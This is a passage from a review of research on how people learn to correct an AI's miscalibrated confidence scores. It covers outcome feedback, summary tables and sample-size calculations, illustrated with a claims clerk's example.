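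In the model, the two groups differed in how quickly they changed w. The learners' rate was 0.14 after right answers and 0.50 after wrong ones, while the non-learners' rates were 0.04 and 0.015. The groups had similar rates for baseline trust, so the non-learners' difficulty was in learning the direction of the scores. The rates don't explain why they had this difficulty, because Li and Steyvers sorted participants by how much they had learned, and a fast learning rate is another way of describing someone who learned a lot.

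One explanation is that people try out rules in order, testing a rising line before a falling one. Some participants may have needed more than 50 trials to think of the falling line, and others may have decided that the scores were random. Someone who thinks of the right rule should improve abruptly, whereas in the model, w passes gradually through zero. Individual learning curves could help distinguish these accounts.

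### How clear the signal was

The experiment's scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Li and Steyvers drew the log-odds of each score from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. With the standard pattern, the mean was 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Since half the answers were right, the log-odds that an answer with a score of log-odds x was right are the difference between the logarithms of the two densities:

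$$\frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2\times 0.5^2}=\frac{4x}{0.5}=8x$$

The ideal w is therefore 8 and the ideal b is 0. This calculation and the figures in the next table use only the paper's parameters. The table's figures also account for scores being rounded to the nearest 10%.

| Score shown | Standard AI right | Overconfident AI right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | under 0.1% |
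| 60% | 96% | 1% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 26% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When the standard AI marked an answer 70%, the answer was almost certain to be right, so even this AI was far from calibrated. Calibration would require a w of 1. The overconfident AI's average score was about 69%, well above its accuracy of 50%, but the answers it marked 80% were right more than 80% of the time. With either AI, participants needed to find the cut-off score and accept every answer above it, and had little need to learn how likely an answer was to be right at each score.

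Participants came close to finding the best cut-offs. A participant's cut-off is the score at which, according to the model, she perceives the AI's accuracy as 50%. Based on the average values of b and w on the last trial, the cut-off was about 48% for the standard pattern (the best is 50%), 66% for the overconfident one (best 73%) and 29% for the underconfident one (best 27%). But the final w was about 2.8, around a third of the ideal 8, so participants' perceived accuracy changed much more gradually around the cut-off than the AI's real accuracy did.

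Someone who never learned and simply accepted every answer marked above 50% would be correct about 97% of the time with the standard pattern, which is the highest accuracy anyone could achieve. Participants ended at 86% with that pattern, so they improved largely by learning to take the scores at face value. With the overconfident and underconfident patterns, the same rule would be correct only about 75% of the time. Participants reached 87% and 88%, which they could not have done without moving the cut-off. This is the best evidence in the experiment that people can correct for scores that are too high or too low.

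A real AI's scores would be much less informative. The scores in the experiment had an AUROC of about 0.998, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 in most published tests on factual questions. If Li and Steyvers had moved the two distributions closer together to match those values, even an ideal observer would have been correct only about 64% to 77% of the time. The correlation between score and outcome was about 0.89 in the experiment and 0.30 in the clerk's table, so about seven outcomes would be enough to detect it in the experiment, compared with 85 for the clerk. Fifty trials were therefore ample practice, but a clerk can't expect to learn as much from her first fifty claims.

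### Weaker signals and other things to do

In an earlier study, *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people sorted 192 noisy images into 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle. They classified each image alone, saw an AI's advice, gave a final answer and then saw the correct one. Each participant worked with one of three AIs: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. About half the participants saw the AI's confidence as shades of green, with darker shades for more likely categories. The others saw only its top choice.

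Displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% for users of the best AI but lowered them by 23% for users of the worst. If users of the worst AI would otherwise have been right 80% of the time, they would now be right about 75% of the time. Displaying confidence had no clear effect for users of the middle AI. It also raised the odds that people changed their initial answer after advice from the two weaker AIs, by 56% and 41%, and lowered those odds by 30% after advice from the best one.

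Seeing 192 outcomes did not remove the harm from the worst AI's confidence display. It may have reduced the harm, but Tejeda Lemus and colleagues pooled the trials, so a large early loss followed by recovery would look the same as a steady, smaller loss. They suspect the display misled people because the worst AI also had the largest calibration error. Their design can't test this because accuracy and calibration changed together from one AI to the next.

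The display differed from Li and Steyvers's in ways that could make learning harder. To correct the scores, participants had to remember how often categories in a particular shade of green had been right, and they could see several shades at once. The extra coloured categories may also have influenced people by suggesting new answers, an effect unrelated to calibration. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because only 47 people worked with the worst AI, and the paper says the regression adjusts for image noise but doesn't mention adjusting for differences between participants.

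The two studies are therefore compatible. In the dots task, people could do better than chance only by learning what the scores meant, while in the image task they could also use their own judgement and had a second skill to practise. The clerk's job is more like the image task, although she sees a number and could keep a record of it.

### Correcting a human adviser's confidence

Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers or take their confidence at face value?*, used smaller distortions and noisier confidence. On each of 120 trials, 60 participants watched two fictitious advisers judge whether an alien was on the left or the right. The advisers showed their confidence with a slider, and participants then saw the correct answer. Every 30 trials, participants also saw each adviser's number of correct answers and average confidence. After the 120 trials,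 they made 60 bets without feedback, relying only on the advisers, who now always disagreed.

One test used two equally accurate advisers, one calibrated and the other underconfident by about 15 points. If the calibrated adviser is 80% confident and the underconfident one is 70% confident, the second is really about 85% likely to be right and is the better one to follow. Someone who fully corrected for this bias would be equally willing to follow either adviser when the calibrated one was 15 points more confident. Participants were instead equally willing when the calibrated one was about 4 points less confident. When both advisers stated the same confidence, participants therefore slightly favoured the calibrated one, who generally sounded surer, although the underconfident one was more likely to be right.

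Another test paired a calibrated adviser with an overconfident one. The full correction would again have been 15 points, this time against the overconfident adviser. The average correction was close to zero, but it varied widely between people.

Yet participants successfully made almost the same correction in a control test, in which the advisers were equally confident on average but one was more accurate. They followed the more accurate adviser unless the other was about 13 points more confident, close to the ideal threshold of 15. They could therefore discount an adviser's confidence, but they did so when he was less accurate than the other adviser and not when he was equally accurate but overconfident.

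This distinction matters for someone who uses a single AI. If she takes an overconfident AI's scores at face value, it will be wrong more often than she expects, and she can become more sceptical without ever comparing its average confidence with its accuracy. In Li and Steyvers's model, those surprises lower baseline trust directly. Stanciu and Fiser's participants had to track how two people's confidence compared with their results. During the learning phase they mostly watched, responding only on occasional attention checks. Any of these differences might explain why they corrected so little, and so might the slider, which had no numbers.

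People can also dislike miscalibration without correcting for it. In a 2013 study by Sah, Moore and MacCoun that Stanciu and Fiser discuss, an adviser's calibration affected how credible people rated him, but had no detectable effect on how far his advice changed their estimates. Pescetelli and Yeung, in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), likewise found higher trust ratings for calibrated advisers than for uncalibrated ones. They found no significant effect of time on the task, and so no sign of gradual learning. Lower reported trust in an overconfident AI would therefore be poor evidence that its users had learned to correct its scores.

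### Do beliefs change gradually?

An error-correction model changes its beliefs after every outcome, but people often report the same belief as before. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials on each task. After every trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then stated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. The stated belief didn't change in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials.

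The researchers compared the changes in people's stated beliefs with those of an ideal Bayesian learner, who combines her starting belief with the evidence according to the laws of probability. A slope of 1 would mean that people's beliefs moved as far as the ideal learner's. The slope was 0.494 over all trials and 0.949 over the trials on which the stated belief moved. The second figure overstates how well people learn, because it leaves out every trial on which they didn't change their belief. But it shows that the overall slope of about 0.5 comes largely from averaging trials with no change and trials with substantial changes, rather than from consistently small changes.

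Participants revised their belief about the AI's accuracy more often when the outcome was further from what they had expected. They also revised it slightly more often at the start of a task, on about 37% of the first three trials compared with 29% to 33% of later ones. Some participants never changed their stated belief in all 30 trials, although the outcomes surprised them just as much on average. Their beliefs started an average of 29.5 points from the AI's real accuracy, close to the other participants' 30.5, and were still 29.5 points off at the end, when the others' average error had fallen to 21.1.

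A participant's belief can change without her reported number changing. For example, she may move from 72% to 74% in her own mind and leave the slider at 70. Biswas and colleagues can't distinguish this from a real failure to learn. The stated beliefs do seem to reflect something that guides behaviour, since the original analysis, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), found that they strongly predicted when people let the AI decide.

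The way researchers ask for estimates may produce the steps. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) discusses evidence that people's estimates move in jumps when changing an answer takes more effort than leaving it alone. The paper also reanalyses ship-identification experiments in which students made 120 to 160 decisions. After each decision, they judged how likely an automated adviser was to be right next time, using a slider that always started at 50. Their judgments moved towards the adviser's real accuracy but lagged behind it and never fully reached it. In most conditions that accuracy changed during the experiment, which would cause some lag by itself.

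The most recent outcomes had a large effect on these judgments. This fits error correction better than it fits a Bayesian learner who assumes that accuracy is fixed and so gives the first outcome as much weight as the latest. But other processes could also produce this effect. A person might judge from one or two recent cases, or keep two running estimates, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly, and switch to the quicker one after a large surprise. Strickland and colleagues set out to compare several of these accounts on the same judgments. Li and Steyvers fitted only error correction, so their results show that it can reproduce the average course of learning but don't rule out the alternatives.

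The difference would show most clearly in how the clerk responds to a single mistake the AI made with high confidence. If she learns by small corrections, each such mistake will slightly lower her trust in 90% scores, whereas if she learns in steps, her trust may not change until one of several mistakes makes her revise the whole scale. A graph of trust averaged over fifty clerks could look smooth in either case.

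### Learning over several sessions

Studies lasting days or weeks have so far looked at people's overall use of an AI, or at other forms of uncertainty, rather than at how people learn to correct percentage scores. In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022), 257 business students in South Korea rated the credit of 30 companies in three sessions over about two months. The students gave an initial rating, saw an AI's rating without a confidence score, and then chose whether to revise their own. They learned how well they had done only at the end of each session.

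Participants accepted the advice on about a third of the ratings. Even when they accepted it, they tended to stay near their initial rating if it was far from the AI's. The later journal article, *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), covers six studies of the same length and reports that initial ratings became more similar to the AI's over time. According to the research team's summary, *The Confidence Equation* (Journal of Management Studies), accuracy and reliance on the AI both rose across the sessions, but people rarely gave up their first impression completely.

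Those gains could come from learning about credit rather than about the AI. The AI was more accurate than the students, so students who got better at rating companies would also move closer to its advice, whatever they thought of it. A comparison group that practised without an AI would have separated the two kinds of learning. If the clerk agrees with her AI more often after a year, it may likewise be unclear whether she has learned about the AI or become better at the task herself.

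In *Missing Pieces* (2024), ride-hailing and delivery drivers used a scheduling tool on seven working days. The tool estimated what they would earn, and each day's earnings showed them how accurate the estimate had been. Some drivers saw a single figure and others saw a range from a bad week to a good one, which expresses uncertainty in dollars instead of as a chance of being right. Before using the tool, drivers who saw the range trusted the tool more (4.18 on a five-point scale) than those who saw the single weekly figure (3.34). After the seven days, both groups were at about 3.5, although the final questionnaire used different questions. A third group saw the same range with more cautious wording and started at 3.37, so the early advantage depended on how the tool phrased its estimate.

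Trust rose from day to day on average, and it was higher when drivers felt they had earned at least what the tool predicted. But only 33 of the 51 drivers finished the study. If the disappointed ones left first, average trust among those who remained would rise even if no driver's trust changed.

Li and Steyvers's participants had one short session, with no later test of what they remembered. If people remember a learned cut-off as well as they remembered the one-cue rules in the older experiments, they should still know it from one working week to the next. A clerk who uses several AIs, each with its own cut-off, might partly confuse the cut-offs, as people did with cues they learned side by side.

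## Feedback after each decision and feedback as a summary

The clerk can learn from the supervisor's ruling on each claim how often her AI is right at a given confidence score. Her office could also give her aggregate feedback, such as a monthly table of how many answers at each score were right. Both kinds of feedback come from the same outcomes, but with the rulings alone she has to keep count in her head.

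A ruling arrives while she still remembers the claim, so she may also notice that the AI overlooked an exclusion for flood damage. The table would show only one more wrong answer at 80% confidence.

### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose that answers marked 80% are really right 70% of the time. How many of them would the clerk need to see before she could tell? That depends on how often she is willing to be wrong. By the usual standard, she accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a score that is accurate and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that is off by this much. If p₀ is the claimed accuracy and p₁ the true one, the number of answers she needs is:

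$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.400+0.84\times 0.458}{0.10}\right)^2\approx 137$$

The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. Out of 137 answers, she would expect about 110 to be right if the score were accurate and 96 if it were too high. She would reject the score if 100 or fewer were right. After only 20 answers, she would have about an 11% chance of detecting that the score was too high.

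Smaller errors take far longer to find. If the true accuracy were 75%, she would need 528 answers.

All 137 answers must have the same score. If an AI uses five scores equally often, a user has to check about 685 answers to see 137 at any one of them. The clerk's AI uses three scores, and the formula gives these numbers for the accuracies in her original table:

| Score | True accuracy | Answers needed at that score | Claims she must check |
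|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 191 | 478 |
| 80% | 65% | 63 | 158 |
| 100% | 90% | 16 | 80 |
| All scores (average 76%) | 64% | 95 | 95 |

The 100% row needs a different calculation because one wrong answer disproves certainty. With sixteen answers, she has about an 80% chance of seeing a wrong one. For the last row, the variances in the formula are averages over the three scores.

She can therefore tell after about 95 claims that the scores are too high overall, but she needs five times as many to be sure about the 60% answers. Checking several scores separately also raises the risk of a false alarm. With three accurate scores, the chance that at least one looks wrong is 14%, compared with 5% for a single score. Keeping the overall chance at 5% raises the number of answers needed from 137 to about 181.

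These figures apply if she remembers every outcome equally well. If she instead learns by error correction with a learning rate of 0.1, her belief is only as precise as an average of 19 outcomes, no matter how long she has used the AI.

A table of results avoids this problem, and it can include other people's cases. If ten clerks each check 20 claims a day and the AI gives 40% of its answers a confidence score of 80%, the office collects 137 such answers within two days. A clerk working alone would need more than three weeks. But the pooled table is a good guide for each clerk only if the others use the same AI on similar claims.

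### A table of accuracy by score

Small counts can make a table misleading. Here is what an office might see after its first 100 answers from a different AI:

| Score shown | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 6 | 5 | 83% | 44–97% |
| 65% | 14 | 8 | 57% | 33–79% |
| 75% | 30 | 20 | 67% | 49–81% |
| 85% | 45 | 37 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 38–96% |

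Every confidence score in the table lies inside its plausible range, so a perfectly calibrated AI could have produced these results. Such an AI would get at least five of six answers right about 16% of the time at 55% confidence, and would make at least one mistake in five answers about 23% of the time at 95% confidence. Someone who looked only at the accuracy column would conclude that the AI is most accurate when it is least confident, and might start accepting 55% answers without checking them and become suspicious of 95% ones.

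The expected calibration error has the same weakness. It is 7.3 percentage points for this table, but even a perfectly calibrated AI would average between 6 and 7 points with these counts, because chance differences in either direction add to the total.

Merging the rows with few answers helps. The two lowest scores together have 13 right answers out of 20, or 65%, and the two highest have 41 out of 50, or 82%. Accuracy now rises with the score, from 65% to 67% to 82%. Writing "5 of 6" instead of "83%" would also show the reader how little evidence there is. After merging, she can no longer tell whether 95% answers are better than 85% ones, but she couldn't tell that reliably from the original table either.

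### Training people's own probability judgments

The best evidence on summaries comes from attempts to make people's confidence in their own answers more accurate. In the classic study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980), participants answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions, stated the probability that each answer was right, and received detailed feedback at the end of every session. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) reports that these were general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, and that the feedback included a graph of the participant's accuracy at each level of confidence. A researcher discussed the feedback with the participant for five to ten minutes.

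Participants' calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the gain came after the first summary. A second experiment with three sessions found the same pattern. The gains carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to need no training on some tasks.

The people in the 11-session experiment never learned the right answer to any question, so they improved from summaries alone, according to a follow-up, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). In the follow-up, 15 people from the two experiments answered 500 new or long-forgotten questions three months to a year after their training. Their stated probabilities were on average 3 percentage points below their accuracy, while those of 12 untrained people were 6 points above. The trained people claimed certainty for 10%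 of their answers and got 96% of those right, compared with 22% and 85% for the untrained people.

Training didn't make people better at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of a question. For every 10 points that accuracy rose from hard questions to easy ones, confidence rose about 3 points among trained people and almost 4 among untrained people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledge that the trained group may have looked well calibrated partly because the test was about as hard as the training questions. On easier questions, the trained group would have been underconfident.

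The follow-up also tested eight people who had read the research on overconfidence, including the two authors. All eight were underconfident, by 7 points on average. They knew that people tend to be too sure but had no measurement of their own error, and they seem to have overcorrected. If an office told its clerks that "the AI is overconfident" but not by how much, they might overcorrect too.

Stone and Opel describe a study by Benson and Önkal (1992) that tested two kinds of summary feedback on people forecasting football games. Feedback about calibration improved calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence, but didn't change discrimination. Feedback about discrimination improved neither. That makes sense, since people can learn that they are bad at telling winners from losers without learning how to do it better.

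In their own experiment, Stone and Opel asked 84 students with little knowledge of art history to judge 100 slides of artworks, giving the probability that each came from the later of two periods. Then 29 students received a graph of their own calibration, with a few minutes of advice. Another 30 heard a half-hour lecture on the four periods, and 25 had neither. All then judged 100 more slides. For the harder half of the slides, the results were:

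| | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration graph | 18.8 points | 10.6 points | 56% | 58% |
| Lecture | 17.6 points | 18.4 points | 57% | 71% |
| Neither | 18.8 points | 16.8 points | 58% | 60% |

The graph reduced overconfidence, and the lecture improved discrimination. On the easier slides, the overconfidence of students who heard the lecture rose from 4 points to 11, although their accuracy also rose. Students who saw the graph went from 4 points overconfident to 2 points underconfident. They had been advised mainly to avoid extreme probabilities, and they seem to have applied this advice to every slide.

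The evidence that the graph helped is somewhat limited. It reduced overconfidence on the hard slides more than no training did, but on the easy slides its effect on overconfidence wasn't reliably different from no training. On a broader measure of calibration, the three groups' changes didn't differ reliably. The graph also came with personal advice, which may account for some of the benefit.

From these summaries, people mostly learned to lower their confidence overall, which is like correcting baseline trust in an AI's scores. None of the experiments shows that a summary makes people more sensitive to differences between cases. This may matter less for someone using an AI, because a table of accuracy by score shows her how steeply accuracy rises with the score, so she doesn't have to judge that from her own feelings of certainty.

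A summary can also be too condensed to help. In two experiments with 610 and 871 people, Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, looked for a form of training that takes fewer resources. They based the feedback on a scoring rule, a formula that awards points according to the stated probability and the outcome. Calibration did not improve. A likely reason is that a low score can come from ignorance, bad luck or misplaced confidence, and the person can't tell which. A calibration graph shows the direction and size of the error at each confidence level.

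### Why did outcomes work for AI scores?

Learning the outcome of each decision seems to do little on its own to improve people's own calibration. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites earlier research that supports this, and its own experiment is consistent with it. 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous and learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials. They were right about 70% of the time, but almost half of their judgments were either at most 10% or at least 90%. By the paper's estimates, a cell that participants gave a 90% chance of being cancerous had only about a 65% chance.

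They then practised with an AI's predictions and took a test without it. Calibration improved only in the group that had seen the AI's cautious original probabilities. When people in that group said 90%, they were now right about 77% of the time. Calibration stayed about the same in the other two groups, which had seen either the AI's answers alone or its better-calibrated, more extreme probabilities. Both groups were still overconfident after seeing 100 outcomes and then practising with the AI.

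Yet in Li and Steyvers's dots task, people learned to correct an overconfident AI within 50 trials, possibly because the evidence of overconfidence was much stronger. When the AI reported 60% confidence, it was right about 1% of the time. If that score were accurate, four wrong answers in a row would occur less than 3% of the time, so a participant could discover the error from four outcomes. An office worker would need 137 outcomes to detect a 10-point gap between an 80% score and the AI's actual accuracy.

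Strong evidence can't be the whole explanation, though. The blood-cell novices' error was also large, and by the sample-size formula, about 16 judgments at 90% would have been enough to detect it. On average, they made nearly 50 judgments at one extreme or the other, but apparently didn't use this evidence to correct their confidence.

The tasks also differed in what people had to do. In the dots task, they accepted or rejected each of the AI's answers, so finding a confidence cut-off was enough. In the blood-cell task, they had to give a probability. The dots participants would have looked much less successful if they had been judged on their probability estimates. According to Li and Steyvers's model, after 50 trials with the overconfident AI, they thought an answer given with 70% confidence had just over a 60% chance of being right, when the true figure was 26%. They put the chance at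 about 32% for an answer given with 60% confidence, when the true figure was 1%.

It may also be easier to judge another source than oneself. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) investigated whether people are overconfident because they look for evidence for their chosen answer and disregard evidence against it. Participants in the dots study had no answer of their own to defend. They could also see the AI's score and only had to reinterpret it, whereas a person correcting her own confidence must first notice how sure she feels and then state a different number. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that people would need a similar counter-intuitive, two-stage process to adjust for difficulty.

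Two other experiments help to separate these explanations:

| Experiment | Whose reliability | Response | Size of the error | Learning from outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Steyvers | An AI's | Accept or reject | Very large | Strong |
| Biswas and colleagues | An AI's | Number from 0 to 100 | About 30 points at the start | Partial |
| Stanciu and Fiser | Human advisers' | Choose an adviser | About 15 points | Little or none |
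| *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* | Their own | Number from 0 to 100 | About 25 points at 90% | Little or none |

Judging another source wasn't enough for people to learn well in all of the first three experiments. Stanciu and Fiser's participants corrected very little, even with regular summaries of each adviser's results and confidence. Their task required only a choice, so the need for graded judgments can't explain this. It seems more likely that an error of 15 points was too small to notice among noisy outcomes, or that people didn't compare the two summary figures.

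The strength of the evidence and the simple decision are therefore the better-supported explanations, though the support is indirect because the experiments also differ in length, stimuli and measures. A researcher could test whether the type of response matters by showing everyone the same scores and outcomes, and asking half of them to accept or reject each answer and the other half to give a probability. Telling some people that the scores came from an AI and others that they came from their own earlier judgments could test whether the source matters.

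These results suggest that if the AI's error is large, the clerk may learn roughly which scores to accept from rulings alone. She is less likely to learn from them that an answer scored at 80% has a 65% chance of being right.

### Summaries given to users of AI

A user also compares the AI's confidence with her own, so a summary of her calibration could change how she uses the AI. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Are You Really Sure?* that feedback on people's calibration brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. In a later study by the same team, calibrating people's confidence improved their decisions with an AI. People rejected fewer of the AI's right answers but accepted its wrong ones as often as before.

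In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) gave people summaries of their own accuracy and let them compare it with that of an AI, which gave no confidence scores. Participants judged whether moving dots were drifting left or right, and on any trial they could wait one second for the AI's recommendation. They knew the AI was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard trials. Without help, people were right on about 95% of easy trials and 52% of hard ones, so the best strategy was to ask for advice on every hard trial and none of the easy ones.

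In an experiment with 162 students, some saw a summary after every block of 80 trials. It gave their accuracy on easy and hard trials and the number of times they had asked for advice. Overall, the summaries had no effect on how often students asked. Practising hard trials beforehand mattered more. Students who had practised hard trials asked for advice on 40% of the hard trials in the test, while those who had practised only easy ones asked on 30%.

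For students who had only easy practice, the summaries seem to have backfired. Those who saw summaries asked for advice on 15% of all trials, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Liang and colleagues suggest that students may have used the summaries to track their own improvement instead of comparing themselves with the AI. They call this interpretation tentative, but it suggests that people may not use a summary to make the comparison its designer intended.

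Their next experiment showed that comparison to all 65 students. Each summary included the AI's accuracy, and students earned a bonus for doing well on hard trials. Half of them also learned the best strategy in advance, and after every block they saw how much better or worse they would have done by following it. Even these students asked for advice on only 56% of hard trials, compared with 47% in the other group, and that difference could be due to chance. Requests on hard trials rose over the session, but because every student saw summaries, the experiment can't show whether the summaries caused the rise.

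People may ignore a known accuracy figure because they hope to do better themselves. Liang and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes and others in which participants used students' grades to guess who had won honours. Participants were given a simple rule that was right 70% of the time, and some also read that people who tried to beat it did much worse. Most departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than it would have. They departed from it more when they received feedback during the task. Seeing outcomes during a task can therefore undermine a good summary, because each failure of the rule looks like a case that a careful person might have got right.

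In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) varied how much detail participants got about an AI's accuracy. The 272 participants guessed whether people earned more than $80,000 a year, in 10 practice cases and 40 paid ones. The AI was right in 80% of the cases. After each decision, all participants learned whether they had been correct.

| Information about the AI | Participants' accuracy |
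|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence score for the case | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did reliably better than people without an AI. The single overall figure added little, which is unsurprising because users can't tell from it which answers to doubt. To calculate accuracy on similar cases, the researchers grouped people by features such as age and education and counted how often the AI was right in each group. This summary is matched to the case at hand, although a calibration table would group cases by score instead of by features.

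Both displays also misled people. The researchers chose the AI's wrong answers so that half came with a figure below 80% and half with one above it. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, participants in both groups accepted fewer of the wrong answers with low figures but more of those with high figures. Those who saw accuracy on similar cases did slightly better than the confidence-score group on both kinds, but the difference could be due to chance. Learning the outcome after every decision was not enough to stop the figures from misleading people, perhaps because the AI was wrong in only eight of the 40 paid cases.

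None of these experiments compares outcomes with summaries for the same AI confidence scores. Liang and colleagues compared summaries against no feedback during the test, and Behzad and colleagues gave everyone outcomes. Neither team showed users a table or graph of accuracy by confidence score. The case for giving the clerk such a table therefore rests on the arithmetic of small samples and on studies of people's own confidence. A direct test would give one group outcomes, another the table and a third both, and then measure baseline trust and confidence sensitivity in each. The AI's errors would need to be as modest as those of real systems, because people can learn the cut-off without a table when the error is as obvious as the one in the dots task.

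## Learning without outcomes or with delayed ones

Suppose the clerk's supervisor stops ruling on individual claims. The AI still shows a score with each answer, but the clerk no longer finds out which answers were right, so she can't check whether the scores are accurate. Many decisions at work are like this, because nobody checks them or the results take months to arrive. Experiments suggest that people in her position mostly believe the scores, and that they also judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them.

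### Taking the scores at face value

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. For each photo, participants gave their own answer, saw an AI's answer with its confidence score and then gave a final answer. People were right about 65% of the time on their own. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence score was 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest. All participants worked through 10 practice photos and 30 test photos without learning the right answers.

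After the practice photos, participants read definitions of an underconfident, a well-calibrated and an overconfident AI and chose the one they thought matched theirs. Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of people with the overconfident one chose correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most thought their AI was well calibrated. They had little way to tell, because their only evidence of the AI's accuracy was how its answers compared with their own. Reported trust in the AI also didn't differ reliably between the three groups.

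Yet the scores strongly affected what they did:

| Average score | Switched to the AI's answer | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

The misuse rate measures how often people switched to a wrong answer, and the disuse rate measures how often they didn't switch to a right one. The disuse rates look high even for the calibrated AI because they seem to count cases where participants had already given the right answer. Otherwise the gains in accuracy couldn't have been so large.

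One would expect this from people who believe the scores. Someone who is right 65% of the time has a reason to keep her own answer when the AI reports 60% confidence and to switch when it reports 80%. But the AI was equally accurate in both cases, and confidence scores that were 10 points too high or too low reduced the benefit participants got from having an AI by about 40%.

### Telling people that the scores are wrong

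In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave each of another 126 people one of the same three AIs, with extra help during practice. Participants read at the start whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. After each practice photo, they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end of practice they saw the AI's overall accuracy and their own. They again got no feedback on the 30 test photos.

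This time, 76% of people with the underconfident AI and 74% of people with the overconfident one described it correctly. They probably remembered the opening page, because ten outcomes were far too few to show whether the scores were too high or too low. The overconfident AI had an average confidence score of 80% on the ten practice photos and got seven right, one fewer than its scores implied.

Knowing about the error didn't reliably improve people's results. Compared with the first experiment, people with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often, and their misuse rate fell from 41% to 32%. But they also passed up correct advice more often, and their disuse rate rose from 73% to 80%. The AI raised their accuracy by 8.0 points, not reliably more than the 7.2 points in the first experiment. People with the underconfident AI had learned that it was more accurate than its confidence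 scores suggested, so they should have accepted more of its answers, but their behaviour didn't change reliably. Their accuracy rose by 7.0 points, compared with 6.5 in the first experiment.

People who hear that an AI's confidence scores are too low should raise their baseline trust in it, but trust in the underconfident AI's predictions was lower in the second experiment (4.4 on a seven-point scale) than in the first (5.0). Trust in the overconfident AI was also lower, at 4.4 compared with 5.2. Participants apparently took inaccurate confidence scores as a sign that the AI itself was poor. Li and colleagues suggest that people apply social expectations to computers, so that overconfidence seems arrogant and underconfidence seems like a lack of skill. Seeing that the AI was right only 70% of the time might also have disappointed participants, but users of the calibrated AI saw the same figure,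 and their trust was about as high as in the first experiment.

The wording of the page may have contributed to the overcorrection. The page didn't give the size of the AI's error, and its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A participant who took 20 points off an 80% score would have got 60%, which was below her own accuracy and a good reason to reject the answer. The wording can't explain the results for the underconfident AI, though. Its users read about an AI that reports 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, which should have made them too trusting.

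Everyone in the second experiment received the opening page, the ten outcomes and the accuracy figures together, so the results can't show what effect each one had. The comparison with the first experiment is also weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues randomly assigned people to AIs within each experiment but didn't randomly assign them to one experiment or the other. A firmer comparison, within the second experiment, shows that even with all this help, people gained reliably less from the miscalibrated AIs than from the calibrated one, which added 12.5 points. So if the office tells the clerk only that her AI's scores are too high, she may do no better than if it had told her nothing.

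### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

Without rulings, the clerk can still compare the AI's answers with her own. If she is right more often than not, an accurate AI will agree with her more often than an inaccurate one. On a yes-or-no question, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If h is her accuracy, a is the AI's accuracy and their errors are independent, then:

$$\text{agreement}=ha+(1-h)(1-a)$$

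Suppose a user is right about 70% of claims. An AI with 90% accuracy will agree with her on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of them, and an AI with 60% accuracy on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. The 30-point difference in accuracy produces only a 12-point difference in agreement. If h is her own accuracy, each extra point of AI accuracy adds 2h − 1 points of agreement, which is 0.4 in her case. If she were guessing, every AI would agree with her half the time, and she would learn nothing about its accuracy from how often it agreed.

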